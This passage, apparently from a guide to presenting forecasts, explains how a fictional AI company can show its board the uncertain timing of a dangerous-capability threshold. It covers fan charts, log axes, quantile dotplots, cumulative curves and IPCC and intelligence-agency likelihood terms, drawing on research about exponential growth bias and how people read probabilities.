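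She can get a better starting point by combining the minimum with what she expected before the test. Suppose the company tests a new model four months from now. The trend predicts a time horizon of 24 hours, with an 80% interval of 12 to 48 hours, and the result is "at least 16 hours". She removes the simulation runs in which the time horizon is below 16 hours, about 23% of the total. Among the rest, the median is about 28 hours and the 80% interval is about 18 to 52 hours. Starting from 28 hours instead of 16 shortens the lead time by over three months, to 10 months.

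This method relies on the trend in the range where the test no longer provides evidence. The forecaster can't tell from a result of "at least 16 hours" whether the new model is much better than the trend predicts, because a model at 30 hours and one at 150 hours would both get that result.

An open circle at 16 hours with an upward arrow would show that the result is a minimum. The forecaster should also draw a line across the chart at 16 hours, labelled "Our tests are unreliable above this level". The company's threshold is ten times higher than that line. Directors would see that the present tests could not confirm that a model was still below the threshold or show when it had crossed. They may decide to pay for longer tasks or for tests of the dangerous ability itself, or to treat the threshold as crossed once the company can no longer rule that out.

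The axis must also extend well above the ceiling. If it stopped at 16 or 20 hours, the dots for newer models would bunch together near the top, and directors could mistake the limit of the tests for a slowdown in progress.

### When a fan hides two separate outcomes

A fan works well when outcomes near the middle are the most likely, but sometimes they are not. The BIS survey gives the example of 2020, when the economy's path depended on whether a Covid-19 vaccine would arrive in time. A forecast halfway between the two cases would have described neither. Britton and colleagues wrote in 1998 that the Bank could use a distribution with two humps if two distinct scenarios were nearly equally likely, though it might then have to change the rule for drawing the bands.

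Suppose the fictional company is about to try a new training method that has a 50% chance of working. If it fails, time horizons will keep doubling every four months and reach about 96 hours in a year. If it works, they will double every two months and reach about 768. Suppose also that each of these figures has an 80% interval running from two-thirds of it to one and a half times it. A single fan would then have these values at month 12:

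| | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Lower edge | 74 hours |
| Median | 270 hours |
| Upper edge | 1,000 hours |

The median of 270 hours falls in the gap between the two cases, and there is only about a 1% chance that the time horizon will end up between 200 and 370 hours. Yet the line through the middle of the fan would lead directors to expect something close to 270. The median would also be unstable, jumping from about 146 hours to about 504 if the chance of failure fell from 55% to 45%.

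The chance of being late doesn't have this problem, because the simulation only counts the runs above 160 hours. Here that chance is about 53%, which comes from nearly all the runs in which the method works and about one in 20 of those in which it fails. But even if the 53% is correct, it doesn't show directors how much the chance depends on whether the method works. If the company will know that within three months, the board may want to start the safeguards now and decide about further training then.

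The forecaster can check for this problem by plotting a histogram of the simulated time horizons for month 12 before she draws the fan. The ranges for the present, faster and slower pace overlap, so her main forecast has one peak, with a long tail towards high values, and a single fan is acceptable. For the new training method, she should draw two narrower fans on the same chart, one for success and one for failure, and label each with its 50% chance.

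## Showing fast growth and the time left

The fictional company's fan chart has an axis on which each doubling takes up the same height. Directors used to charts of sales or costs may misread it, and they would misread an ordinary axis in a different way. Either mistake could make them act too late. If time horizons double every four months and the safeguards take 12 months to build, the company has to start work by the time the best model reaches 20 hours, one-eighth of the 160-hour threshold. A director who waits until the model reaches 80 hours, half the threshold, will have four months left.

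### Why people underestimate exponential growth

Exponential growth can look modest for a long time. *Microbial Primer*, a 2026 introduction to how epidemics grow, gives the example of a drop of water in an empty Olympic swimming pool. If the number of drops doubles every ten seconds, the pool overflows in six minutes. After five minutes it is only about 1.5% full, and ten seconds before the end it is half full.

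Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat exponential growth as if it followed a straight line. According to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the plan for a review of research on the bias, it occurs even among people with an advanced education in mathematics. An AI researcher on the board may therefore need as much help understanding exponential growth as the other directors.

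In a classic 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people the start of a series that grew by a factor of e, about 2.7, every year, and asked for its value in 1979, the tenth year. If the growth continued, the answer was e^10, or about 22,000. Nine in ten people answered with less than half of that.

Wagenaar and Timmers later expressed the result as a formula in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. People extended a series that follows y = e^(bx) as if the exponent were βbx, with β typically below 0.2. A director who applied a fifth of the exponent to the fictional company's trend would expect a time horizon of 18 hours a year from now, whereas the trend leads to 96. Extra data points did not improve people's estimates, so adding more past models to the chart probably won't correct the bias.

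In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people misperceived growth much less when it was shown as decreasing numbers or graphs, though only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave the statistically correct answer. The company could therefore report the threshold divided by its best model's time horizon. This ratio, which drops below 1 once the model passes the threshold, is about 13 now and would fall to 6.7, 3.3 and 1.7 at four-month intervals.

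At least 320 later works cite the 1975 experiment, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presents it as a case of flawed research. Experiments that ask people to continue a series are also hard to interpret, because someone who gives a low answer may have misjudged the growth or may expect it to slow down, which can be reasonable. *COVID-19, mathematics education, and the evaluation of expert knowledge* compared two models of the daily number of people who fell ill in Germany before its first lockdown. Experts had warned of exponential growth, but a straight line accounted for about 96% of the variation and an exponential curve for about 42%.

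A director who doubts that time horizons will keep doubling every four months is not necessarily biased. The forecaster should ask whether the director disagrees with the trend or underestimates how much growth it implies. If they disagree about the trend, they can discuss it by changing the weights in the forecaster's simulation. If the director underestimates the growth, the forecaster needs to present it more clearly.

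Correcting the underestimate can change what people are willing to do. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that people thought the virus spread linearly, and that correcting this significantly increased their support for social distancing. But people may not know when they need such help. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic and found that the price they would pay had little to do with how much the help would benefit them. The forecaster therefore shouldn't wait for directors to ask for help.

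### The same trend on two axes

Suppose the fictional company's models followed the same trend over the past year. The table shows how high each time horizon would appear on a chart that goes up to 256 hours. The linear axis starts at zero and gives every hour the same height, while the logarithmic axis starts at one hour and gives every doubling the same height.

| Months from now | Time horizon | Height on linear axis | Height on logarithmic axis |
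|---|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1.5 hours | 1% | 7% |
| −8 | 3 hours | 1% | 20% |
| −4 | 6 hours | 2% | 32% |
| 0 | 12 hours | 5% | 45% |
| 4 | 24 hours | 9% | 57% |
| 8 | 48 hours | 19% | 70% |
| 12 | 96 hours | 38% | 82% |
| 16 | 192 hours | 75% | 95% |

On the linear axis, all the models released so far lie in the bottom 5% of the chart, while the threshold is 63% of the way up. A director who looks only at the past models will see a nearly flat line. Time horizons rose by 10.5 hours over the past year and are still 148 hours below the threshold. A straight line continuing that rise would take 14 years to reach the threshold, whereas the trend reaches it in 15 months.

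With the forecast added, the linear chart has a bend where growth seems to take off. Directors may wait for that bend before they act, but its position depends on where the vertical axis ends. If the axis ended at 12 hours, the bend would appear in the past year, and if it went up to 2,000 hours, the bend would come after the model had crossed the threshold.

On the logarithmic axis, the trend is a straight line that directors can follow to the threshold at the right date, but they may misjudge the number of hours. The line rises about as much over the next year as over the past year, although the gain in hours is eight times as large. The present model can handle 12-hour tasks, less than a tenth of the 160 hours the threshold requires, but it is about halfway up to the threshold line, so a director might think it can handle tasks half as long as required.

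In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed people COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Those who saw the logarithmic axis understood less accurately how the pandemic had developed, made less accurate predictions and preferred different policies. In *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, Romano and colleagues therefore called on the media and government agencies to use linear graphs.

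The fictional company can't follow this advice for its fan chart. The upper edge is at 7,200 hours at month 18, so on a linear axis tall enough to show it, the median of 330 hours would be less than 5% of the way up and the threshold would be hard to tell from the bottom of the chart. Directors also mainly need the date on which the trend reaches the threshold, and a logarithmic axis may help them estimate it. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots and found that they extended linear trends precisely and with little bias. A logarithmic axis turns an exponential trend into a straight line, so directors should find it easier to extend by eye, though the poor predictions in Romano's experiment are a reason for caution.

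Labels can reduce the confusion about amounts. The forecaster could mark 8 hours as "one working day", 40 as "one working week" and 160 as "four working weeks", which lie at roughly equal distances on the axis. She could write beside the axis that each step up means a task four or five times as long. Explaining the axis in the meeting may help some directors more than others. *The exponential growth bias in graphs* describes an experiment in which people trained in the humanities or in formal sciences such as mathematics took a short lesson. The two groups did equally well beforehand, but the formal sciences group learned more from the lesson.

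Because the axis can change which policies people prefer, a company could also pick the axis that favors the decision it wants. It should choose one axis in advance and use it at every meeting.

### Doubling times and months gained

The wording of a forecast also affects how well people understand it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) tested this in March 2020 on 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering. The students read about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Without protective measures, cases would grow by 26% a day, or double every three days, and reach about a million in 30 days. With measures such as hand-washing and social distancing, cases would grow by 9% a day, or double every eight days, and reach a million in about 80 days.

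Each student saw either growth rates or doubling times, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or the time until there were a million cases. Students were not supposed to use a calculator.

| Wording | Underestimated growth without measures | Underestimated benefit of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, answer in cases | 90% | 94% |
| Doubling time, answer in cases | 67% | 87% |
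| Growth rate, answer in time | 42% | 44% |
| Doubling time, answer in time | 21% | 36% |

The errors also differed in size. When students were given growth rates and asked for case numbers, the median student expected 15,000 cases after 30 days (the correct answer was a million) and thought the measures would prevent 8,600 cases (the correct answer was about 985,000). When students were given doubling times and asked for answers in days, the median student correctly answered that cases would reach a million in 30 days and that the measures would gain 50 days.

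The students underestimated growth even when they knew about the bias. Among those who gave their answers as numbers of cases, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group believed that most other participants' answers were too low, yet most underestimated the growth themselves. A warning on the board page that "growth is exponential" is therefore unlikely to be enough.

The last row of the table slightly overstates how well the wording worked. Schonger and Sele counted students as biased only if they underestimated the growth, so a student who answered ten days instead of 30 was not counted as biased. The numbers also made mental arithmetic easier, because ten doublings multiply a number by about 1,000. But students who were given the doubling time and asked for the number of cases could have used the same shortcut, and two-thirds of them still gave too low a figure.

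The company should therefore say that time horizons "double every four months", rather than "grow by 19% a month", and give the result as a lead time. It should also use lead times when the board is deciding whether to slow down. Suppose the board could lengthen the doubling time from four months to five by using less computing power for training. The forecaster could tell directors that the time horizon in a year would be 63 hours instead of 96, or that the company would have nearly four more months before its models reached the threshold. The second version is easier to compare with the 12 months that the safeguards will take.

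### How readers mistake a range for something definite

Giving the lead time in months avoids the problem of the curved line, but directors still have to read the uncertainty in it. An interval bar is the simplest chart for this. For the fictional company, the bar would run from month 7 to month 26, with the median marked at month 14.

Readers may mistake such a bar for something other than uncertainty, which researchers call a deterministic construal error. *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from weather forecasts, citing work by Savelli and Joslyn. When a forecast gives a range for the day's highest temperature, some people mistake the bottom of the range for the day's lowest temperature.

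Directors could easily make a similar mistake, because they often see project schedules, where a bar from month 7 to month 26 means that work begins in month 7 and finishes in month 26. A director might conclude that the danger will build gradually over those 19 months and that nothing can happen before month 7. The forecast is for a single event whose date is unknown, with a one-in-ten chance that it comes before month 7.

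Readers can make the same kind of error with the cone on American hurricane maps. The cone shows where the centre of the storm may go, and widens because the forecast is less certain further ahead. Someone who mistakes the cone for the storm will think the storm is growing and that places outside the cone are safe. The company's fan chart also widens, so it needs a sentence underneath, such as "The fan widens because we know less about later months."

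Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a range written in words may be less prone to such misreadings than a picture. The sentence already on the board page, "7 to 26 months, with a one-in-ten chance of it happening sooner", is probably safer than a bar because it says what the ends mean. It still doesn't show how the chance changes between the ends.

### Showing the lead time as 20 dots

A quantile dotplot shows a distribution as a small number of equally likely dots. Readers can then find a probability by counting. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, developed it for bus arrival times on phone screens. The company's forecaster can make one from the 10,000 lead times in her simulation:

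1. Sort the lead times from shortest to longest.
2. Take the 250th, the 750th, the 1,250th and so on up to the 9,750th, which gives 20 values.
3. Draw a dot for each value above a timeline, and stack the dots that fall in the same three months.

The result looks like this, turned on its side:

| Months from now | Dots | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | ● | 1 |
| 6 to 9 | ● ● ● | 4 |
| 9 to 12 | ● ● ● ● | 8 |
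| 12 to 15 | ● ● ● | 11 |
| 15 to 18 | ● ● ● | 14 |
| 18 to 21 | ● ● | 16 |
| 21 to 24 | ● | 17 |
| 24 to 27 | ● | 18 |
| 27 to 30 | ● | 19 |
| Over 30 | ● | 20 |

Eight of the 20 dots fall before month 12, so there is about a 40% chance that the safeguards will be late. If the forecaster left out the possibility of a change of pace, only six dots would fall before then. She should not pick 20 simulation runs at random, because that would usually put anywhere from five to ten dots before month 12, and the picture would change each time she drew it.

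Directors can also use the dots to test a different plan. If the company could finish the safeguards in nine months, four dots would fall before the work was done, so the chance of being late would be 20%. If the work took 15 months, 11 dots would fall before it was done, and the chance would be 55%.

Directors can also read the chart in the other direction, starting from the risk they will accept to find a date. In Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example*, a page from the makers of a charting tool, someone willing to miss the bus 2 times out of 20 counts two dots from the left to find when to be at the stop. A board that will accept a 20% chance of being late counts four dots and finds that the safeguards must be ready by about month 9, three months earlier than planned.

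Each dot stands for 5%, which matches the rounding on the rest of the page but is too coarse for small risks. If no dots fall before the deadline, the chance of being late is below 2.5%, and one dot means a chance between 2.5% and 7.5%. A board with a limit of 4% couldn't tell from one dot whether the company was within it. Even with 50 dots, each worth 2%, two dots before the deadline would mean 3% to 5%, a range that still includes the 4% limit, so the forecaster should print the number as well.

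### What the bus experiments found

Deciding when to start on safeguards is like deciding when to leave for a bus. The event may come early, but being ready too soon also has drawbacks.

Kay and colleagues tested how accurately people could read probabilities from charts. Their 541 participants, most of whom already used the bus app OneBusAway, each saw four charts. These were a density plot (a smooth hump in which area stands for probability), one dotplot with 20 dots and another with 100, and a stripe plot with a thin line for each of 50 outcomes. Participants used a slider to answer questions such as how likely a bus was to arrive within ten minutes.

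| Chart | Typical spread of estimates when the true chance was 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 dots | 11 percentage points |
| Density plot | 13 percentage points |
| 100 dots | 13 percentage points |
| 50 stripes | 16 percentage points |

People can recognise groups of up to about four objects without counting, and a chart with 20 dots mostly contains small groups. With 100 dots, they seem to give up counting and judge the area instead, as they do on a density plot. *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a blog post by one of the researchers, gives avoiding such error-prone judgements as a reason for using dots.

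The gain of two percentage points over the density plot is small, and it would rarely matter on a page that rounds to the nearest 5%. Participants rated their confidence at 81 out of 100 with the 20-dot chart, compared with 73 for the next best chart. The 20-dot chart was also the only one on which more confident people tended to be more accurate, though the link was weak. Participants found it about as easy to use as the density plot but less attractive, rating its attractiveness at 43 out of 100 compared with 66.

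Fernandes and colleagues then tested whether better charts lead to better decisions. They recruited 408 people online, gave each of them one of ten displays and asked them to make 40 decisions about when to arrive at a bus stop. In one scenario, people earned 8 coins a minute at home and 14 a minute at brunch, and lost 14 a minute waiting at the stop. If they missed the bus, they had a long wait for the next one. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come. The coins counted towards a cash bonus.

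Fernandes and colleagues removed the effect of luck by scoring each choice on its average earnings over all possible arrival times, as a share of the best possible choice's average. People who saw 50 dots ended up at about 97%, five percentage points above people who saw only the most likely arrival time (95% interval, two to eight points). Their choices were also more consistent, with fewer bad ones. Cumulative curves and 20 dots did almost as well, while interval bars and density plots did worse.

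Sentences produced mixed results. People who read that the bus had an 85% chance of arriving at a given time or later did little better than people who saw no uncertainty. Sentences with a 60% or 99% chance worked nearly as well as 20 dots. Fernandes and colleagues think a sentence gives people only one probability, which may not be the one their decision needs. The sentence on the company's page gives the chance of being late with the planned 12 months of work, so it fits the present decision. It would help little if the engineers told the board that the work might take 15 months.

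The advantage of the dots took time to appear. People using the best displays improved by about five percentage points over 40 choices, and the researchers compared the displays at the end. A board decides on safeguards only once or a few times and may never learn whether it chose well. The bus forecasts also came from a model fitted to real arrivals in Seattle. The company's forecast relies partly on its staff's judgement, and showing it as dots makes it easier to read but no more accurate.

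Giving directors probabilities may work better than only telling them when to start preparing. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people had a budget and decided whether to salt roads against ice. People who saw probabilities made better decisions than people who were told the best choice according to a cost-benefit calculation. A strategy that is best on average sometimes leads to salting roads that don't freeze, and after a few such cases people may stop following it. Directors may likewise lose patience with preparations for a danger that hasn't arrived, unless they knew that early preparation would probably be unnecessary on some occasions.

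Five participants in the survey by Kay and colleagues feared that a chart of uncertainty would make them responsible for a wrong decision, whereas without it they could "just blame the app". Directors are responsible either way, but a chart with eight dots before the deadline makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody warned them.

### Cumulative curves and the choice of format

A cumulative curve shows the chance that a model will have crossed the threshold by each month. The fictional company's curve passes through these points, rounded like the other figures on the page:

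| Months from now | Chance the threshold has been crossed |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 12 | 40% |
| 15 | 55% |
| 18 | 70% |
| 24 | 85% |
| 30 | 94% |

Directors can read the chance of being late for any preparation time off the curve, without counting. However, Kay and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrekk and Morgan in which people found cumulative curves unfamiliar, needed training to use them, and had particular trouble finding the mean. Difficulty finding the mean matters less to a board, which needs the median and can read it where the curve passes 50%. People in the bus experiment learned to use the curves well, but they had 40 rounds of practice.

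Directors could also mistake a rising curve for the growth of the models themselves. A director who sees it reach 40% at month 12 might think the model will be 40% of the way to the threshold by then. Fernandes and colleagues used a falling curve, because bus riders want to know their chance of still catching the bus. The company could likewise use a falling curve, which is harder to mistake for improving models. It would show the chance that the safeguards will be in time, which falls from about 80% if they take nine months to 45% if they take 15.

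Curves are most useful for comparing plans. The forecaster can draw one for the present training schedule and one for a slower schedule on the same axes, whereas two sets of dots would get in each other's way. The choice of format depends on what the board is asking:

| The board's question | Suitable format |
|---|---|
| Is the chance of being late above our limit? | A sentence: "about 40%, or 8 in 20" |
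| What if the safeguards take 9 or 15 months? | 20 dots |
| When must the safeguards be ready to keep within our limit? | 20 dots, or 50 if the limit is below 10% |
| How early or late could the threshold come? | A range in words, with the chances outside it |
| How do two training schedules compare? | Two cumulative curves, with the months gained |
| How fast are our models improving? | The fan chart, on a logarithmic axis |

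The case for dots over a plain sentence is weaker for a board than for bus riders. In the bus experiment, people who read a well-chosen sentence did nearly as well as those who saw 20 dots, and directors can ask the forecaster for another probability if they need one. None of these experiments tested directors, or a decision about an event that happens only once. If the page has room for only one picture of the lead time, the 20 dots are still a good choice, because directors can answer several of their own questions by counting. They need a line at month 12 and a short explanation:

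"Each dot is one of 20 equally likely outcomes. Eight of them come before the safeguards are ready. If the safeguards take three months longer than planned, 11 of them will."

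## Putting likelihood and confidence into words

Directors will often discuss the forecast without the board page in front of them, and someone will turn "a 28% chance" into "unlikely" or "a real risk". Either phrase could describe 28%, but "a real risk" suggests the company needs to act sooner. A company can reduce this problem by defining its likelihood terms in advance. The best-known example is the system used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The IPCC also grades the evidence behind its findings, which is relevant to the fictional company because its 28% comes from extending a trend only a few years long.

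### The IPCC's likelihood terms

A likelihood term is a word or phrase with a fixed range of probabilities. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, gave the IPCC's authors seven:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
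| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (over 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The ranges on the IPCC's scale nest inside one another. An outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and one with a 0.5% chance is "unlikely", "very unlikely" and "exceptionally unlikely". "Unlikely" has no lower limit on this scale, whereas people who use the word in everyday speech usually mean that the outcome has some chance of happening, or they would have used a stronger word. The boundaries are also meant to be fuzzy, so the difference between 32% and 34% should matter little.

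According to the IPCC's note, authors with enough information should preferably give the full distribution or a range such as 90–95%, without the terms. The fictional company's forecaster has a full distribution from her simulation, so if she followed the note strictly, she would print numbers.

### Confidence in the evidence

The roofer's forecaster found that rain came within four hours on four of 20 similar days, so she put the chance at 20%. If she had found only five similar days, with rain within four hours on one of them, her estimate would also be 20%, but it would rest on much less evidence. One more day of records would then change it to either 17% or 33%, compared with 19% or 24% if she had started with 20 days.

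The IPCC describes this difference with a confidence level, a verbal grade for how good and how consistent the evidence is. Authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust", based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate the agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". From these two ratings they choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". This step has no formula, and authors may give different confidence levels to findings with the same two ratings. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they give the two ratings without a confidence level.

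Confidence describes the strength of the evidence behind a forecast, not the probability of the event. Some readers may remember the IPCC's 2007 report, which defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance, but the term no longer has that meaning. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. There is excellent evidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a forecaster with no evidence about an event has no good reason to say 50% or any other number.

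The two scales can appear in one sentence. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes an estimate of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The IPCC judged the warming "likely" to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with high confidence, and "very unlikely" to exceed 6°C, with medium confidence. The confidence level applies to the probability, so the IPCC was surer of the first statement than of the second. When a probability comes with no confidence level, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high. By that convention, a bare "28%" on a board page would imply much better evidence than the company has.

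The IPCC used the 2010 note's rules for its fifth and sixth assessment reports, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the organisation. Work on the seventh report has begun, and the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for two workshops that February still cites the note for confidence statements. The IPCC had not reviewed or endorsed that material, but no replacement for the note seems to have appeared since.

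The rules for confidence may change more than those for likelihood. One aim of the workshops was to recommend how systematic reviews, which search for and judge studies by a fixed method, could improve the IPCC's treatment of uncertainty. The briefing suggests borrowing from GRADE, a system for judging evidence that looks at risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), who include the first author of the 2010 note, argue in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that the present method often produces confidence levels based on expert judgement that others can't replicate. They propose basing the levels on systematic reviews where these exist. A company has no systematic reviews of capability trends, but it can write down its reasons for each confidence level.

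### How readers interpret the terms

David Budescu and colleagues showed members of the public sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they thought its terms stood for. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014) extended the test from the United States to 24 countries and 17 languages. People's answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, with "very likely" taken to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, the answers came closer to the IPCC's definitions.

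The word "likely" means different things to different people. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects figures from older studies. In one from 1967, people gave "likely" an average of 72%. In another from 1982, the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%, so about a quarter of people gave 55% or less, which is below the IPCC's minimum of 66% for "likely".

"Unlikely" may do better on average. *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment on how the wording of uncertainty affects decisions, paired the term with 25%. The researchers chose numbers that fit both the IPCC's definitions and the averages people had given in earlier studies. A typical director who reads "unlikely" may therefore imagine a probability close to 28%. But the directors on one board may imagine very different numbers, and they won't notice unless someone says a number aloud. Mastrandrea and colleagues also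 warn that readers may interpret the terms differently depending on how serious the consequences seem.

Experts don't follow the scale reliably either. *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of scientists who had written for the IPCC. Physical scientists knew the guidance better than the other respondents and followed it more often. When respondents chose a confidence level, they relied more on the strength of the evidence than on the amount of agreement. They also gave wider probability ranges for a likelihood term paired with "medium confidence" than for the same term paired with "high confidence", and their ranges agreed only partly with the official ones. A company can't expect its directors to learn these terms from a footnote if scientists who write IPCC reports interpret them this way.

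The terms can also lose their defined meanings when people repeat them. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) cites research showing that the media often use the IPCC's terms without their intended meanings. The same could easily happen in the minutes of a board meeting.

### Objections to having two scales

Readers can confuse likelihood with confidence when a forecast states both. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2023) reports two experiments, with 481 and 624 people, in which both intelligence analysts (41 of the participants) and others mixed up the two. A lower confidence level should make people widen their range of possible values, but it changed their estimate more than the width of their range. A director who reads "a 28% chance, low confidence" may therefore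 conclude that the true chance is lower than 28%.

Another objection to a separate confidence grade is that, in theory, it doesn't change the best bet if the forecaster has already included every doubt in her probability. The roofer should make the same decision at 20% whether that figure is based on five days or 20. But he might reasonably pay more for another forecast if the first was based on only five, because new evidence is more likely to change his mind. A confidence level therefore helps directors decide whether to pay for more tests, which they can't judge from the probability alone.

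The same confidence grade can also cover different problems, since confidence may be "medium" because there are few studies or because many studies conflict. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 proposal by people who helped write the IPCC's guidance. It would replace the confidence levels with five kinds of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. A board that saw "divergent" would know that experts disagree and could ask to hear from both sides.

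Herrando-Pérez and colleagues think the IPCC's vocabulary makes climate science sound less certain than it is. They counted 3,191 likelihood and confidence terms in the fifth report's volume on physical science. In that volume's summary for policymakers, 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", and 59% of the confidence levels were medium or lower. However, these counts leave out some of the firmest findings, because IPCC authors may state a fact without any such term when the evidence is overwhelming. They still show how often readers meet "likely" and "unlikely", the broadest terms, each of which covers a third of the probability scale.

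A reader also can't tell from these terms how a probability was calculated. The IPCC stated that greenhouse gases "likely" caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010. Dethier traces this statement to two studies that had calculated 90% confidence intervals, which are ranges from a method that captures the true value 90% of the time in the long run. The IPCC also used "likely" for its estimate of the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, which it based on probabilities that combined data with prior assumptions. A reader can't recover the 90% or the method from that word. Replacing the fictional company's 28% and 38% with words would also hide a difference in method. The 28% is a share of simulation runs, while the 38%, which allows for a change of pace, depends on colleagues' opinions.

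People can even argue over defined terms. The chapter *Uncertainty* describes the 2021 meeting at which governments approved a summary one sentence at a time. Saudi Arabia's delegate repeatedly raised questions about the defined terms, and at one point preferred "main" to "dominant" because "dominant" was not a defined term. *Uncertainty* argues that the delegation used such points to slow the meeting and raise doubts. A director who wants to postpone a decision could similarly spend half an hour on whether "unlikely" should be "very unlikely", whereas an argument over a percentage would at least be about the forecast.

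### The scales of intelligence agencies

Intelligence analysts face a problem closer to the company's, since they often forecast single events from little evidence. *Intelligence Community Directive 203* (2015) sets the terms that US analysts use for likelihood. British analysts use a probability yardstick with gaps between its ranges.

| United States | Range | Britain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
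| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American ranges don't nest inside one another as the IPCC's do, so an American analyst who calls an event "unlikely" means that its chance is at least 20%. That lower limit is useful to someone preparing for the event.

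A 28% chance is "unlikely" on all three scales. The page's headline figure of about 40% is "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale, "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British scale. The unrounded figure, 38%, falls into a gap on the British scale. A director who has worked in government may well interpret these words using one scale, while a colleague with a background in climate science uses another. If the company uses any such words, it has to print their ranges every time.

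The American directive also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. The IPCC regularly combines them. Irwin and Mandel's results suggest that directors would confuse the two even if reports followed the American rule, but separate sentences at least leave room to explain what the confidence level refers to.

AI companies have an extra reason to be careful, because they already use similar words to name capability thresholds. OpenAI, for example, calls one of its thresholds "High". A director could easily confuse the confidence level, the likelihood term and the threshold in a sentence such as "We have high confidence that the model is unlikely to reach High."

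### Words against numbers

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues tested three ways of explaining the American terms in a study of 924 people. One group saw the range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Another could click to open a table of the ranges, and a third could see each range by moving the mouse over the term. A control group saw the terms alone. With the range in brackets, people's interpretations matched the official meaning 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% in the control group. The other two methods did not help substantially, even though they made the same ranges available. A glossary at the back of a board paper would probably not help much either.

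Even when the numbers were given in brackets, about a third of the interpretations were outside the official range. Some people may not have noticed the numbers, and others may have trusted their own sense of the word more. A percentage without a term leaves less to interpret.

Writers may prefer words because words are quicker to read and don't suggest more accuracy than the evidence supports. Readers may not share this preference. Most of the non-experts in Irwin and Mandel's experiments preferred numbers, while the analysts were about equally divided. Most people in both groups thought numbers were more informative. Dhami and Mandel (2021) argue in *Words or numbers?* that intelligence agencies should give numerical probabilities.

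The choice of words also affects what readers think about. "There is some possibility that the safeguards will be late" makes readers think of reasons why they might be, while "It is doubtful that the safeguards will be late" makes them think of reasons why they won't be, even if both writers have the same probability in mind. In a 1999 experiment by Teigen and Brun, people were much more willing to recommend a medical treatment with "some possibility" of helping than one whose benefit was "quite uncertain", although they gave the two phrases similar probabilities. The main danger of "unlikely" on the company's page is that a director may understand that it means about 28% and still come away thinking about why nothing will go wrong.

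None of these experiments tested company directors, who meet regularly and can agree on definitions, unlike strangers in an online experiment. But the board needs a number to compare with its limit, so the case for printing one doesn't depend much on the experiments.

### Rewriting "unlikely"

Suppose the fictional company's board will accept at most a 20% chance that the safeguards will be late. The simulation gives 28% if models keep improving at their recent pace. A manager who follows the IPCC's definitions writes:

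"It is unlikely that the safeguards will be late."

This is correct, but directors could read it and move on, reassured, even though the risk is well over the board's limit. "Unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 33%, so the same sentence would be correct if the chance were 5%. The board's limit is inside that range, so directors can't tell from the sentence whether the risk is above or below it.

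The manager could state the other side of the forecast:

"The safeguards are likely to be ready in time."

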